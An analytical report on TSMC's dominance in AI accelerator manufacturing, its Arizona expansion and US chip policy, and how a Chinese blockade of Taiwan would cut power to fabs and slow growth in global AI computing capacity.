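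TSMC's share of accelerators is more relevant to AI and higher than any of these figures. Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on TSMC for the processors in their main accelerators. The accelerators TSMC doesn't make are mostly Chinese chips and a few designs that Samsung makes. In the view of the industry site SemiWiki, TSMC has no competition among foundries at 3 nm.

### Why TSMC is hard to copy

TSMC's rivals can buy the same lithography machines. Intel received ASML's first High-NA machine, the newest type, in 2023. Wei told investors that TSMC would wait until 2030, when the technology would be mature and cheaper. TSMC is still ahead, largely because a higher share of the chips it makes work.

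The proportion of working chips is called the yield. A simple model assumes that tiny defects fall at random across the wafer, in which case

Y = e^(−A × D),

where Y is the yield, A the area of the chip in square centimetres and D the average number of defects per square centimetre. A phone processor has an area of about 1 square centimetre. With D at 0.1, about 90 percent of them work, and doubling the defects lowers this only to 82 percent. The B300 contains two processor chips of about 8 square centimetres each. For chips of that size the yield is 45 percent when D is 0.1 and 20 percent when D is 0.2. Some 60 fit on a wafer, so the better fab gets 27 good ones and the worse fab 12, from wafers that cost about the same to process. Nvidia can rescue many flawed chips by switching off the faulty parts, and real yields are therefore higher. But a foundry that is slightly worse at making phone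 chips can be hopeless at making accelerators.

Engineers lower D by finding the causes of defects one at a time. They learn faster when more wafers pass through the fab, and TSMC has the most wafers because it has the most customers. Some of the knowledge exists only in the habits of people who have done the job for decades. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, has said that if a machine breaks at one in the morning in Taiwan, someone fixes it by two, whereas in the United States the repair happens the next day.

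TSMC's Taiwanese fabs are close to one another and to their suppliers of chemicals, parts and repairs, which helps the company adjust production as demand changes. It is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips and moving work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines, which a company with one isolated fab can't do.

TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, about one and a half times the $39 billion that Congress set aside in 2022 to subsidise American chip factories. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company has become more open about the bargaining power this gives it. Wei told analysts in October that he did not want to leave business to anyone else. TSMC is also in talks to use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, on condition that TSMC operates it.

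### Samsung and Intel

Only Samsung and Intel come close enough to TSMC's technology to be serious alternatives. Samsung announced a fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. It later postponed full production to 2025, and industry reports linked the delay to slow federal funding. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips there for Tesla.

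The United States already has a leading-edge fab run by an American company. Intel put its most advanced process, 18A, into mass production in Arizona in late 2025, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. However, Intel built the fab mainly for its own processors and has struggled to attract other customers. It has delayed the opening of its planned Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, and said in July 2025 that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to work with Intel on processors for its AI systems. This helps Intel, but falls short of moving production of Nvidia's accelerators to Intel's fabs.

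A customer that wants to leave TSMC has to redo much of the chip's physical design and make and test trial wafers, which usually takes a year or two. The new supplier's first wafers may also have low yields. Few companies will accept this to guard against a war that may never happen, especially if their competitors stay with TSMC and get better chips sooner. In July 2026, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), TSMC's managers acknowledged that its rivals had money and political support, but argued that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust would decide the competition.

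Packaging is more open to competition. On the same call, TSMC said that packaging capacity was still short and that new competitors would help TSMC because customers could then use more of its wafers. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico. Its method differs from CoWoS, so chip designers have to plan for it from the start, but using it may be a quicker way to finish an accelerator in the United States than waiting for TSMC to build its own packaging plant there.

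### The Arizona site in late 2026

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 as a $12 billion project. The fab has been making 4 nm-class chips in volume since late 2024. The City of Phoenix describes its yields as comparable to those in Taiwan, which is evidence against the old doubt that American workers could run TSMC's process as well as Taiwanese workers do. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

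TSMC's second Arizona fab is behind its original schedule. In December 2022 the company said the fab would start making 3 nm chips in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). It later postponed production to 2028, then moved the date forward because of demand from AI companies. Workers finished the building in 2025. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that equipment was due to start arriving in the fourth quarter of 2026. In October Wei said that installation was under way and production would begin in the third quarter of 2027.

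According to Chen's report, equipment will enter the third fab in September 2027. If the remaining work takes as long as TSMC expects at the second fab, production could start in mid to late 2028. TSMC promises only "by the end of the decade" for the third fab, which will use its 2 nm process and a successor called A16. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the company had begun early construction of a fourth fab and its first Arizona packaging plant. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026 and gave no production date.

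At that ceremony President Trump put the investment at $365 billion. TSMC corrected the figure to $265 billion, including $100 billion that it added in July. The earlier $165 billion covered six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. Fortune (2026) described the July addition as four more fabs, for chips of 2 nm and below. The announcement from NIST (2026), part of the Commerce Department, gives a total of 12 facilities, including packaging plants.

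TSMC has set no deadline for the $265 billion. When asked about the July addition, it said the timing depended on the market and its customers. The total is more than four years of the company's current worldwide spending, most of which is going to Taiwan. Construction already under way is therefore a better guide than the total to what Arizona will produce this decade.

### What still has to return to Taiwan

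In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer of Blackwell processors, the family that includes the B300. Each wafer holds dozens of processors, which cannot be used until they are packaged. The wafers normally go by air from the Phoenix fab to Taiwan, where TSMC cuts them up, joins the good processors to memory from South Korea and sends the packages for testing. The accelerators then go to a server factory, which may well be back in North America, in Texas or Mexico.

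In normal times, shipping wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for finishing hardly matters. Wafers are light and very valuable, so freight is cheap, and a few days in transit add little to several months of manufacturing. If Taiwan were cut off, however, factories in Arizona could keep making processor wafers but would have nowhere to finish most of them.

Packaging limits American independence more tightly than wafer supply does. A 1 GW data centre can run 286,000 B300 accelerators. At two chips per accelerator and 27 good chips per wafer, these need about 21,000 wafers, roughly a month's output for one large fab. The first Arizona fab could supply the wafers for several such data centres a year if Apple and its other customers gave up their share of its capacity. But each accelerator must also be packaged, and together the 286,000 need 2.3 million stacks of memory.

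In June 2026, TSMC and Amkor, an American packaging company, signed a ten-year agreement to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Joseph Chen, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, 2026). Amkor's plant in Peoria, near Phoenix, should begin production in 2028. It was originally due in 2027, but Amkor changed sites after residents objected that the plant's wastewater could pollute farms and the local water supply. TSMC's own packaging plants could also open by 2028, based on the dates in Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026).

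From 2028, it might be possible to make an accelerator without any step in Taiwan, but it would still need memory from South Korea. SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana to package memory stacks, but the chips inside them will come from Korea. Micron has delayed its first New York memory fab from 2028 to late 2030.

The first Arizona fab can make Nvidia's Blackwell processors because they use a 4 nm-class process. Nvidia's next family, Rubin, uses 3 nm, which Arizona will not have until the second fab opens. An accelerator made without Taiwan in 2028 may therefore be one or two generations old. In an emergency that would be much better than having none, but AI companies would not choose it when they could get a newer one.

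### Half of chipmaking by 2029?

The Trump administration has set a goal of making 50 percent of chips in the United States by 2029, when the president's term ends. Officials have been inconsistent about what the 50 percent refers to. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of producing up to half the chips Americans need. In July 2026, Trump said that TSMC was doubling its Arizona plans and that the American share of the chip market would reach 50 percent. The United States had about 10 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity for all kinds of chips in 2022, down from 37 percent in 1990.

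Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied the next day that TSMC had 16 plants planned or under construction in Taiwan, including packaging plants, and that the United States could not reach that number however much it built, according to TechNews 科技新報's *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026). In October TSMC gave slightly different figures for the next few years, with 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. By that count about 30 percent of the new plants will be overseas, but most of the existing industry is in Taiwan.

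TSMC does not publish its capacity for each process, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. It took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 3 nm and 2 nm chips brought in 41 percent of its wafer revenue. Suppose that wafers made up nine-tenths of the total and that these ones sold for an average of $22,000. TSMC then sold

0.41 × 0.9 × $46.7 billion / (3 months × $22,000) ≈ 260,000 wafers a month

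at 3 nm or better, all of them from Taiwan.

The table projects this to the end of 2028 and 2030, still counting only 3 nm and better. It assumes a new fab produces 30,000 wafers a month once it is running well. Taiwan's output grows quickly at first because TSMC is opening two more 3 nm fabs in Tainan and expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027. Arizona has one such fab in 2028 and three in 2030. A Japanese fab that starts production in 2028 reaches full output later. The figures for Samsung and Intel are little more than guesses.

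| Wafers a month | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Taiwan | 450,000 | 600,000 |
| TSMC in Arizona | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| TSMC in Japan | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Samsung and Intel, all sites | 80,000 | 130,000 |
| Share of all output made outside Taiwan | 21% | 29% |
| Share of TSMC's output made outside Taiwan | 8% | 17% |

The last row is the better guide for AI, since TSMC makes most accelerators. The 2030 result depends heavily on Arizona. If the third and fourth fabs there were not ready in time, the share of all output made outside Taiwan would fall from 29 to 24 percent. If Arizona produced twice as much as assumed, the share would rise to 36 percent. In 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group made the somewhat more hopeful forecast that the United States would have 28 percent of capacity below 10 nm by 2032 and Taiwan 47 percent. But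 their definition includes older processes, and TSMC has greatly expanded its plans in Taiwan since then.

None of this gets the United States to half of leading-edge output by 2029 or 2030. Even if Samsung and Intel made all their wafers in America, the country would have about 26 percent of that output in 2030. Matching Taiwan and Japan would take another 14 fabs of the size assumed here. Making half of the chips that Americans use is a looser target, and officials could come closer to it by counting older and simpler chips. Making those chips in America would have some value for carmakers but would do little for the supply of accelerators.

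### Grants, tax credits and the stake in Intel

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in August 2022. By January 2025, the law's incentives programme had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in direct funding and $5.5 billion in loans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). About 59 percent of the funding was for leading-edge processors. The government pays companies as they reach agreed milestones, the last of which is in 2033.

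The programme was slow to start. The Commerce Department announced its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the law passed, and one applicant complained that the process had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected". TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries all held back projects while they waited, so the subsidy at least temporarily delayed some of the construction it was meant to speed up. But a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that chip companies had begun hiring in expectation of the money as early as June 2021, so some of the benefit came before the law passed.

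TSMC's grant was $6.6 billion, plus up to $5 billion in loans. The grant was about 10 percent of the $65 billion TSMC planned to invest at the time and is 2.5 percent of the $265 billion it now plans to invest. Lutnick has suggested that 4 percent or less is about right. The government did not increase the grant for the additional $200 billion, but it does support that investment through the tax credit.

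The credit covers 35 percent of what a company spends on a qualifying fab, up from 25 percent before 2025. On a $20 billion fab it is worth $7 billion, more than TSMC's entire grant. A fab qualifies only if construction begins before 31 December 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab 27 days before that date, possibly to meet the deadline. Unless Congress extends the credit, the fabs that TSMC has promised but not started will not qualify, and the CHIPS Act's funding will run out at about the same time.

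In August 2025 the US government converted its support for Intel into a shareholding, with Intel receiving $8.9 billion and the government getting 9.9 percent of the company. The government can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. Intel's finance chief said the arrangement was meant to discourage a sale of that business.

The government may make money on its Intel shares, which it couldn't do with a grant. But the deal also released Intel from the construction milestones in its original award, so the public gave up its main way to ensure that the money was used to build factories. Government ownership doesn't solve Intel's main problem, a lack of customers, but it does tempt officials to press American chip designers to use Intel. Some pressure might be justified to keep a second supplier in business, though the designers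 would suffer if Intel's chips turned out worse.

### The chip tariff and the agreement with Taiwan

Trump prefers tariffs to grants. In March 2025, when TSMC raised its US investment commitment from $65 billion to $165 billion, he said chips made in Taiwan would face a 25 percent tariff, and Lutnick credited tariffs with the new investment, CBS News reported. TSMC has said it is expanding because of customer demand. Both explanations are probably partly true. Demand explains why TSMC is building so many plants, since most of them are in Taiwan, where US tariffs give it no reason to build. The threat of tariffs helps explain why more of the others are in Arizona.

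On 14 January 2026, Trump used Section 232 to impose a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced AI chips, but he exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other uses. The tariff fell mainly on chips that pass through the United States to customers abroad, including in China. A broader tariff would have hurt the AI companies that the administration wants to help. If the imported accelerators for a 1 GW data centre cost $20 billion, a 25 percent tariff would add $5 billion, about the price of an on-site plant to power the whole data centre. The proclamation left open the possibility of a wider tariff later.

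The next day the United States and Taiwan announced a trade agreement that uses this threat. Washington lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would support another $250 billion through credit guarantees. A guarantee is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower defaults, so adding the two figures overstates the investment considerably. TSMC's plans account for a large part of the first $250 billion, and the company had announced much of that before the agreement.

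The agreement also exempts some chip imports from Section 232 tariffs for companies that build plants in America. A company can import up to 2.5 times its new plant's planned capacity tariff-free during construction, and 1.5 times once the plant is finished. A company building a fab for 30,000 wafers a month could bring in the equivalent of 75,000 a month from Taiwan during construction and 45,000 after the fab opened. This sensibly avoids penalizing companies for imports they can't yet replace. But the exemption is valuable only if companies expect a broad tariff, and January's narrow tariff gives them some reason to doubt that one is coming.

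### Workers, water and Taiwan's export rules

TSMC earns less when it manufactures in America, but it can afford this because its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is about 66 percent. The company expects overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points over the next few years. On the revenue it forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, a reduction of 3 to 4 points would be $1.6–2.1 billion a quarter. The Arizona subsidiary's profits have been erratic, falling from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million (a little over $1 million) in the third, according to TrendForce (2025).

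In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install chipmaking equipment. Arizona's construction unions objected to its plan to bring workers from Taiwan. In December 2023 the two sides agreed that TSMC would support local training and the unions would accept some foreign specialists. Production started in late 2024, ahead of the revised schedule. The wider labour shortage will last longer. The Semiconductor Industry Association projected that 67,000 (58 percent) of the jobs the industry would create between 2023 and 2030 would go unfilled. TSMC is now recruiting for several fabs at once and competing with Intel and Amkor for many of the same workers.

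Fabs rinse their wafers with large amounts of very pure water, and Phoenix is in a desert, though water has not stopped construction so far. TSMC is building a plant that should let it recycle at least 90 percent of its water. It expects to complete the plant in 2028, the year after the second fab is due to start operating, so the site's demand for fresh water will probably grow before it falls.

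Taiwan also limits what TSMC can take abroad. By May 2025 its government was planning tighter controls on exports of advanced processes and on overseas chip investments, according to Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025). Officials later described an "N−2" test, under which the processes TSMC uses abroad should be two generations behind its newest at home. They want to protect jobs and tax revenue, and many Taiwanese also believe the world's need for their chips helps protect them from attack.

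So far the rule has mattered less than the time it takes to build a fab. TSMC began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and will start making them in Arizona nearly five years later. By then it will have been making 2 nm chips in Taiwan for almost two years. The rule could start to limit what TSMC makes in Arizona if construction there speeds up as much as Washington hopes. AMD says it plans to use A14, the generation that follows 2 nm and A16, in Arizona, but TSMC has given no date for making A14 there. It expects to start volume production of A14 in Taiwan in 2028.

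## What a blockade of Taiwan would do to chip output and computing power

TSMC's fabs in Taiwan need constant power, and the island generates most of its electricity from fuel that arrives by ship. A navy could therefore halt chip production by stopping those ships, without attacking a fab. Serious power shortages could begin within two weeks because Taiwan stores very little of the fuel it uses most.

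### The island's fuel supply

Taiwan imported over 94 percent of its energy in 2024, according to EIA's *Taiwan Analysis Brief* (2026). Its last nuclear reactor closed in May 2025, which leaves wind, solar and a little hydropower as its main domestic sources. Nearly half of its electricity comes from liquefied natural gas (LNG), which exporters cool to about −162°C to shrink it to a six-hundredth of its normal volume. LNG needs special ships, terminals and insulated tanks, whereas power stations can pile coal outdoors.

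| Fuel | Share of electricity in 2025 | Stock, in days of normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 48% | 12 |
| Coal | 35% | 40 |
| Oil | about 1% (2024) | 140 |
| Renewables | 13% | none needed |

Most of these figures come from CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*, but the oil share is from the EIA. Most other sources put the gas reserve at 11 days. The large oil reserve does little for the power supply because few Taiwanese power stations burn oil.

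TSMC uses about 9 percent of Taiwan's electricity, and CSIS expects its share to reach 15 percent around 2030. Taiwan generated 286 TWh in 2024, so TSMC's current share is about 26 TWh a year, or an average of 3 GW. The electronics industry as a whole uses nearly a quarter of the island's electricity, according to the Atlantic Council.

All of Taiwan's imported gas comes through three terminals, and one of them, Yung-An in the south, has 57 percent of their combined capacity. The EIA puts the three terminals' capacity at about 1,000 billion cubic feet a year, while Taiwan imported over 1,100 billion in 2025. The terminals are already full, so Taiwan can't easily build up a reserve by importing faster when a crisis looks likely.

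### The gas shock of 2026

At the end of February 2026, the war between the United States, Israel and Iran all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, and attacks damaged Qatar's main gas export plant. Simorre (2026) calculates in *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* that Qatar had supplied a third of Taiwan's LNG, enough for 16 percent of its electricity. A buyer that holds 11 days of stock and still receives 66 percent of its supply runs out after about 32 days (11/0.34), because the stock only has to cover the missing 34 percent.

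CPC, the state company that imports all of Taiwan's LNG, found replacements well before then. It bought cargoes from the United States and Australia, including some originally bound for Japan and South Korea. Simorre reports that Japan and South Korea apparently cooperated, partly because they wanted to keep Taiwan's chip factories running. By 9 March the government had lined up 20 cargoes, enough to last through April. In May it had enough to last through September and reported no shortages of electricity or oil since the war began, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026).

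Taiwan's state power company, Taipower, expected the Hormuz disruption to raise its fuel costs by more than NT$120 billion ($3.77 billion) in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026). The government chose to absorb the increase instead of raising electricity prices before November's local elections. It also asked a coal plant to produce more. In September, Qatar extended its suspension of LNG shipments to Asian and European buyers into November and early December, according to Bloomberg's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026).

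The same war threatened Taiwan's supply of helium, which fabs use for cooling and for finding leaks. Helium is a by-product of some gas fields, and about 86 percent of Taiwan's came from Qatar in 2025. Simorre found that TSMC, which can recycle up to 80–90 percent of its helium, had seen no significant effect by April, while smaller chipmakers without recycling equipment faced longer waits and shrinking margins.

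Taiwan got through the crisis because other countries still had gas to sell and its own ports were open. In a blockade, money and help from friendly countries would be much less useful, since even a cargo borrowed from Japan has to dock in Taiwan. If no shipments arrived, Taiwan would have only 11 days of gas.

### The CSIS war games

The most detailed public study of a blockade is *Lights Out?* (Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025), which reports on 26 war games set in 2028. Teams played the governments and commanders on each side, and a model calculated the results. In 19 of the games, according to CSIS's briefing *Report Launch* (2025), the organisers fixed how far each side would escalate. China's options ranged from coast guard crews boarding merchant ships to attacks on American forces and bases in Japan. On the other side, Taiwan might be alone, the United States might only escort ships,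 or it might strike the Chinese mainland. In five free-play games, the teams chose their own level of violence and could look for a way out. The briefing does not account for the other two games.

The games modelled 20 weeks, and each turn covered one week. One module determined which ships were available to sail to Taiwan, another calculated how many of them got past the Chinese forces, and a third estimated how much electricity and economic activity the delivered cargo would support. The players saw the results and then decided what to do the following week.

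As a baseline, the war game's team calculated what would happen if no imports arrived. Coal runs out in week nine, and electricity production falls to 20 percent of normal, enough only for emergency services. At that level all manufacturing stops, including chipmaking, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). When oil runs out in week 26, production falls to 16 percent. That is consistent with the table, where sources other than gas and coal supplied about 16 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, most of it from wind and solar.

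The worst shortages would come in week nine, but serious ones would start in week two, when the gas runs out. Coal plants, which ran at a little over 60 percent of capacity in 2024, could then replace about a third of the gas-fired power by running at 85 percent. Taiwan would have roughly 65 percent of its normal electricity, but a 40-day stock of coal would last only 29 days at that rate. In CSIS's model the coal lasts until week nine, so the model must be based on a larger stock or strict rationing. A Taiwanese public think tank estimates that the island could hold out for more than 40 days without imports if it used all its stocks and renewables.

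In one of the fixed games, China attacks ships at sea, while American and Taiwanese forces escort convoys but don't strike the Chinese mainland. Commercial ships refuse to go further than Japan, so American and Taiwanese ships take on their cargo there. These ships follow the Japanese island chain towards Taiwan, staying in Japanese waters as far as Yonaguni, and then cross the open sea. Taiwan's electricity production drops to a low of 35 percent in a week when no convoy sails, but is back to 100 percent by week 20. By then, the two sides together have lost over a hundred merchant ships, dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft, and suffered thousands of casualties.

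This recovery depends on several assumptions built into the scenario. The United States decides to intervene, a question on which CSIS takes no position. Japan lets its ports and waters serve as the last stop before a war zone. China doesn't bomb Taiwan's power grid. In the games where it did, Taiwan had great difficulty keeping the electricity on. The fixed games also can't show whether Taiwan would give in, because they lock both sides into a scenario. Jacob Heim of the RAND Corporation, who played on the Chinese side, said at the launch event that a blockade works only if Taiwan decides to capitulate, and that nobody can know in advance what its threshold is.

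The panel at that event disagreed about two of these judgements. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said he would not rely on convoys, a tactic designed to counter Second World War submarines, and would spread the ships out until they neared Taiwan. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, said the United States should stay out altogether. If it did, the zero-import baseline would be a better guide than the convoy game, although some ships would probably still get through.

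### Inside a fab without power

If a blockade caused power shortages, Taiwan's government would have to decide which customers lose electricity first. Oxford Economics' *Silicon's Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026) notes that the authorities have historically protected strategic industries and let households and lower-value manufacturers bear the burden. If supply fell to 35 percent of its normal level, as in the convoy game, TSMC would need about a quarter of the remaining electricity. The government could perhaps provide this if people accepted long blackouts at home. At 20 percent, TSMC would need nearly half, and hospitals and water pumps would have to go without. The nearby plants that supply TSMC's fabs with gases, chemicals and purified water would need power as well.

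Fabs run around the clock and cope badly with interruptions. Pumps maintain a vacuum inside many of the machines, and fans push filtered air through the clean rooms. A power failure ruins many of the wafers that are in the middle of a step, and dust begins to settle on the rest. In June 2019 a 13-minute power cut hit Kioxia's memory-chip fabs in Yokkaichi, Japan, and the company needed about a month to recover. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, for several days. Samsung had enough warning to shut down in an orderly way, but recovery still took about six weeks, and the shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers.

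A blockade would also stop deliveries of everything else a fab uses. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern, comes mainly from Japan and spoils within months. Supplies of sulphur, which refineries produce from oil and gas, are also at risk (Taipei Times, 2026). Lithography machines need regular replacement parts and help from ASML's engineers, whom the company might well evacuate. Without those parts and engineers, a fab would keep running at first, but its machines would drift out of adjustment and defects would increase. Output of accelerators would fall first because they are large chips, and extra defects ruin a far greater share of large chips than of small ones.

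No company has restarted a leading-edge fab after months without power. Kioxia and Samsung restarted after brief clean-room outages, and they could order any part and fly in specialists. After a long blockade, engineers would have to clean the rooms, recalibrate thousands of machines and run test wafers before they could trust the process again. This could plausibly take three months, and could easily take six. The first new wafers would then take about three months, and packaging and testing perhaps another month. With a three-month restart, a 20-week blockade could therefore interrupt accelerator deliveries for almost a year.

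### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China could also impose a quarantine, a milder measure in which its coast guard would stop and inspect ships in the name of law enforcement, without declaring war. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, so it could present this as an internal matter. A blockade, by contrast, cuts off a territory's shipping by military force and is an act of war. Swift considers a quarantine the least dangerous of China's options and an invasion among the most dangerous.

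A quarantine might hardly affect chip exports, since finished chips leave by air. Its effect on chip production would depend on how much it disrupted gas deliveries. Taiwan needs about 300 cargoes of gas a year, or six a week, at about 3.7 billion cubic feet per cargo. A small number of coast guard ships could inspect all the carriers. But if every inspection took five days, Taiwan would lose five days of supply only once, because the carriers would then arrive at their usual rate, each five days late. To empty Taiwan's gas tanks, China would have to keep lengthening the delays, turn ships away or frighten their owners into staying away.

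This makes a quarantine adjustable, much like an export licence. Chinese officials could hold up gas for a week, see what Taipei offered and let the next ship through. During the 2026 crisis, Beijing already argued that unification would solve Taiwan's shortages of gas and oil. Other governments might find a quarantine hard to respond to. Kavanagh doubts that countries would join a coalition merely because their ships had to divert to other ports, and she expects the American public to lose interest sooner than it would during an invasion.

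A full blockade is harder to adjust, especially once the first ships have sunk. It also takes longer to succeed than an invasion, and Heim pointed out that China would have to sustain it for an unknown period. Kavanagh called a blockade a bad way to start an invasion because it uses up weapons and alerts everyone else.

An invasion would do the most lasting damage to chip supply. Fighting on the island could destroy power stations and fabs and kill or scatter the engineers who run them. Restoring supply might then require building new fabs, not just restarting existing ones as after a blockade, and much of the knowledge needed to run the new fabs well could be gone.

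### Computing power when new chips stop

Data centres outside Taiwan would keep working, because installed accelerators need electricity and cooling but not regular deliveries from TSMC. People could go on using AI models as before. Companies would install more accelerators for a month or two, because some would already have left Taiwan. After that, new supply would come mainly from Samsung, Intel and Chinese fabs. TSMC's fabs in Arizona would keep making wafers, but few of these could be turned into finished accelerators there before 2028.

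The loss is the growth that would otherwise have happened. If computing capacity normally doubles every d months and nothing new arrives for h months, capacity at the end of the halt is

2^(−h/d)

of what it would have been. With a doubling time of 10 months, a 12-month halt leaves the world with 44 percent of the capacity it would have had. That doubling time is now out of date. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling about every seven months, which lowers the figure to 30 percent. If shortages of power and memory slowed growth before the blockade began, the loss would be smaller.

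| Length of halt | Doubling every 7 months | Every 10 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 81% | 86% |
| 6 months | 55% | 66% | 74% |
| 12 months | 30% | 44% | 55% |
| 24 months | 9% | 19% | 30% |

Some supply would continue. If a tenth of the expected new capacity still arrived, the 30 percent would become 37 percent, and with a fifth it would be 44 percent. But accelerators break down, and their owners couldn't replace them during a halt. Once growth resumed at its old rate, computing power would stay about a year behind its former path unless chipmakers built extra capacity.

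AI companies would have to ration the chips they already had. Training new models and serving existing users compete for the same machines, so prices would rise and some training runs would be delayed. Progress would continue, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. The American power shortage would ease, since data center developers would have sites with a grid connection but no accelerators to put in them.

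The halt would hurt American companies most, because they own the most accelerators and buy most of the new ones. Chinese companies would also lose their supply of Taiwanese chips, but mainland fabs could keep making accelerators as long as they had parts and materials. China's share of the world's computing capacity would probably rise, even as the total fell far below its expected level.

### What it would cost the world

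Published estimates of the economic damage differ mainly in what they include. In *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022), the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Rhodium assumed that Taiwan's trade with the world would stop, and left out sanctions, military responses and most knock-on effects. The largest item in the estimate was $1.6 trillion a year in lost revenue for companies that need Taiwanese chips.

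*Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (Bloomberg Economics, 2024) models the combined effects of missing chips, disrupted shipping, sanctions and tariffs, and a shock to financial markets. In its blockade scenario, first-year output falls by 5 percent worldwide, 8.9 percent in China and 3.3 percent in the United States. In its scenario of a war that draws in the United States, world output falls by about 10 percent, or $10 trillion, and Taiwan's falls by 40 percent.

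Chips account for so much of the damage because products such as cars and servers can't be sold if they lack even one. TSMC's revenue, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, is about $187 billion a year, less than 0.2 percent of world output, but the losses would be many times the value of the missing chips. Both estimates predate much of the recent spending on AI, which has increased the value of the data centres and companies that depend on TSMC, so they probably understate that part of the loss. The financial shock is the most uncertain part of Bloomberg's figure, because it depends on whether investors expect the fighting to spread.

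### Making Taiwan harder to blockade

Larger fuel stocks are the most obvious remedy. Taiwan's legal minimum for gas will rise by only three days, to 14, in 2027. CPC and Taipower are also working to triple the island's terminal and storage capacity, and the new terminals should reduce the dependence on Yung-An. Coal offers much more for the money. Taiwan could stockpile several months' worth and maintain old plants for emergencies, as it already does with two units totaling 2.1 GW at Hsingda. In the CSIS baseline, Taiwan still has 80 percent of its electricity in week eight if it has built up its inventories and made other preparations.

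Taiwan's official energy plan goes in the other direction, aiming for 50 percent gas, 30 percent renewables and 20 percent coal by 2030. When CSIS modelled greater efforts towards green energy, electricity fell to 20 percent by week eight, slightly earlier than with the present system. The cause is the switch from coal, which is easy to store, to gas, rather than the growth of wind and solar power, which need no imported fuel. Taiwan could close its coal plants in normal times but keep them ready with fuel on site, which would cost some money but cause very little pollution.

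Nuclear power would help more in a blockade than its usual share of electricity suggests, because a reactor needs new fuel only about every 18 months. The two reactors at Maanshan could supply roughly 15 TWh a year, which is about 5 percent of Taiwan's normal electricity supply and more than half of what TSMC uses. If a blockade cut Taiwan's supply to 20 percent of normal, the reactors would raise it by a quarter. But the grid would have to stay stable enough for them to operate, and fighting nearby might force them to shut down.

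On 28 November 2026, Taiwanese voters backed a return to nuclear power by about 7.4 million to 4.6 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The vote does not authorise a restart. Wu (2026) reports in *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* that the cabinet still insists on assured safety, a solution for nuclear waste and social consensus. Taipower applied in March to restart the Maanshan nuclear plant, and CSIS thinks 2028 is the earliest possible date. Kuosheng, the other candidate, would take until about 2030 or later.

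More fuel would help little if missiles destroyed the grid. CSIS recommends hardening the electrical system, noting that Taiwan, unlike Ukraine, has no land borders through which allies could send supplies. Spare transformers would be especially valuable because new ones take years to arrive. Small generators and batteries near hospitals and water works could free some of the remaining power for industry, but they wouldn't keep a fab running for long by themselves.

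Taiwan is also looking for safer suppliers. CPC plans to invest up to $4.4 billion in an Alaskan gas project and buy 6 million tonnes of LNG a year, about a quarter of Taiwan's current imports. The gas could arrive no earlier than 2032, according to Focus Taiwan's *台湾中油、アラスカLNG600万トンを毎年調達へ* (2026). This would make Taiwan less vulnerable to another crisis in the Gulf, but the gas would still have to get past any Chinese blockade.

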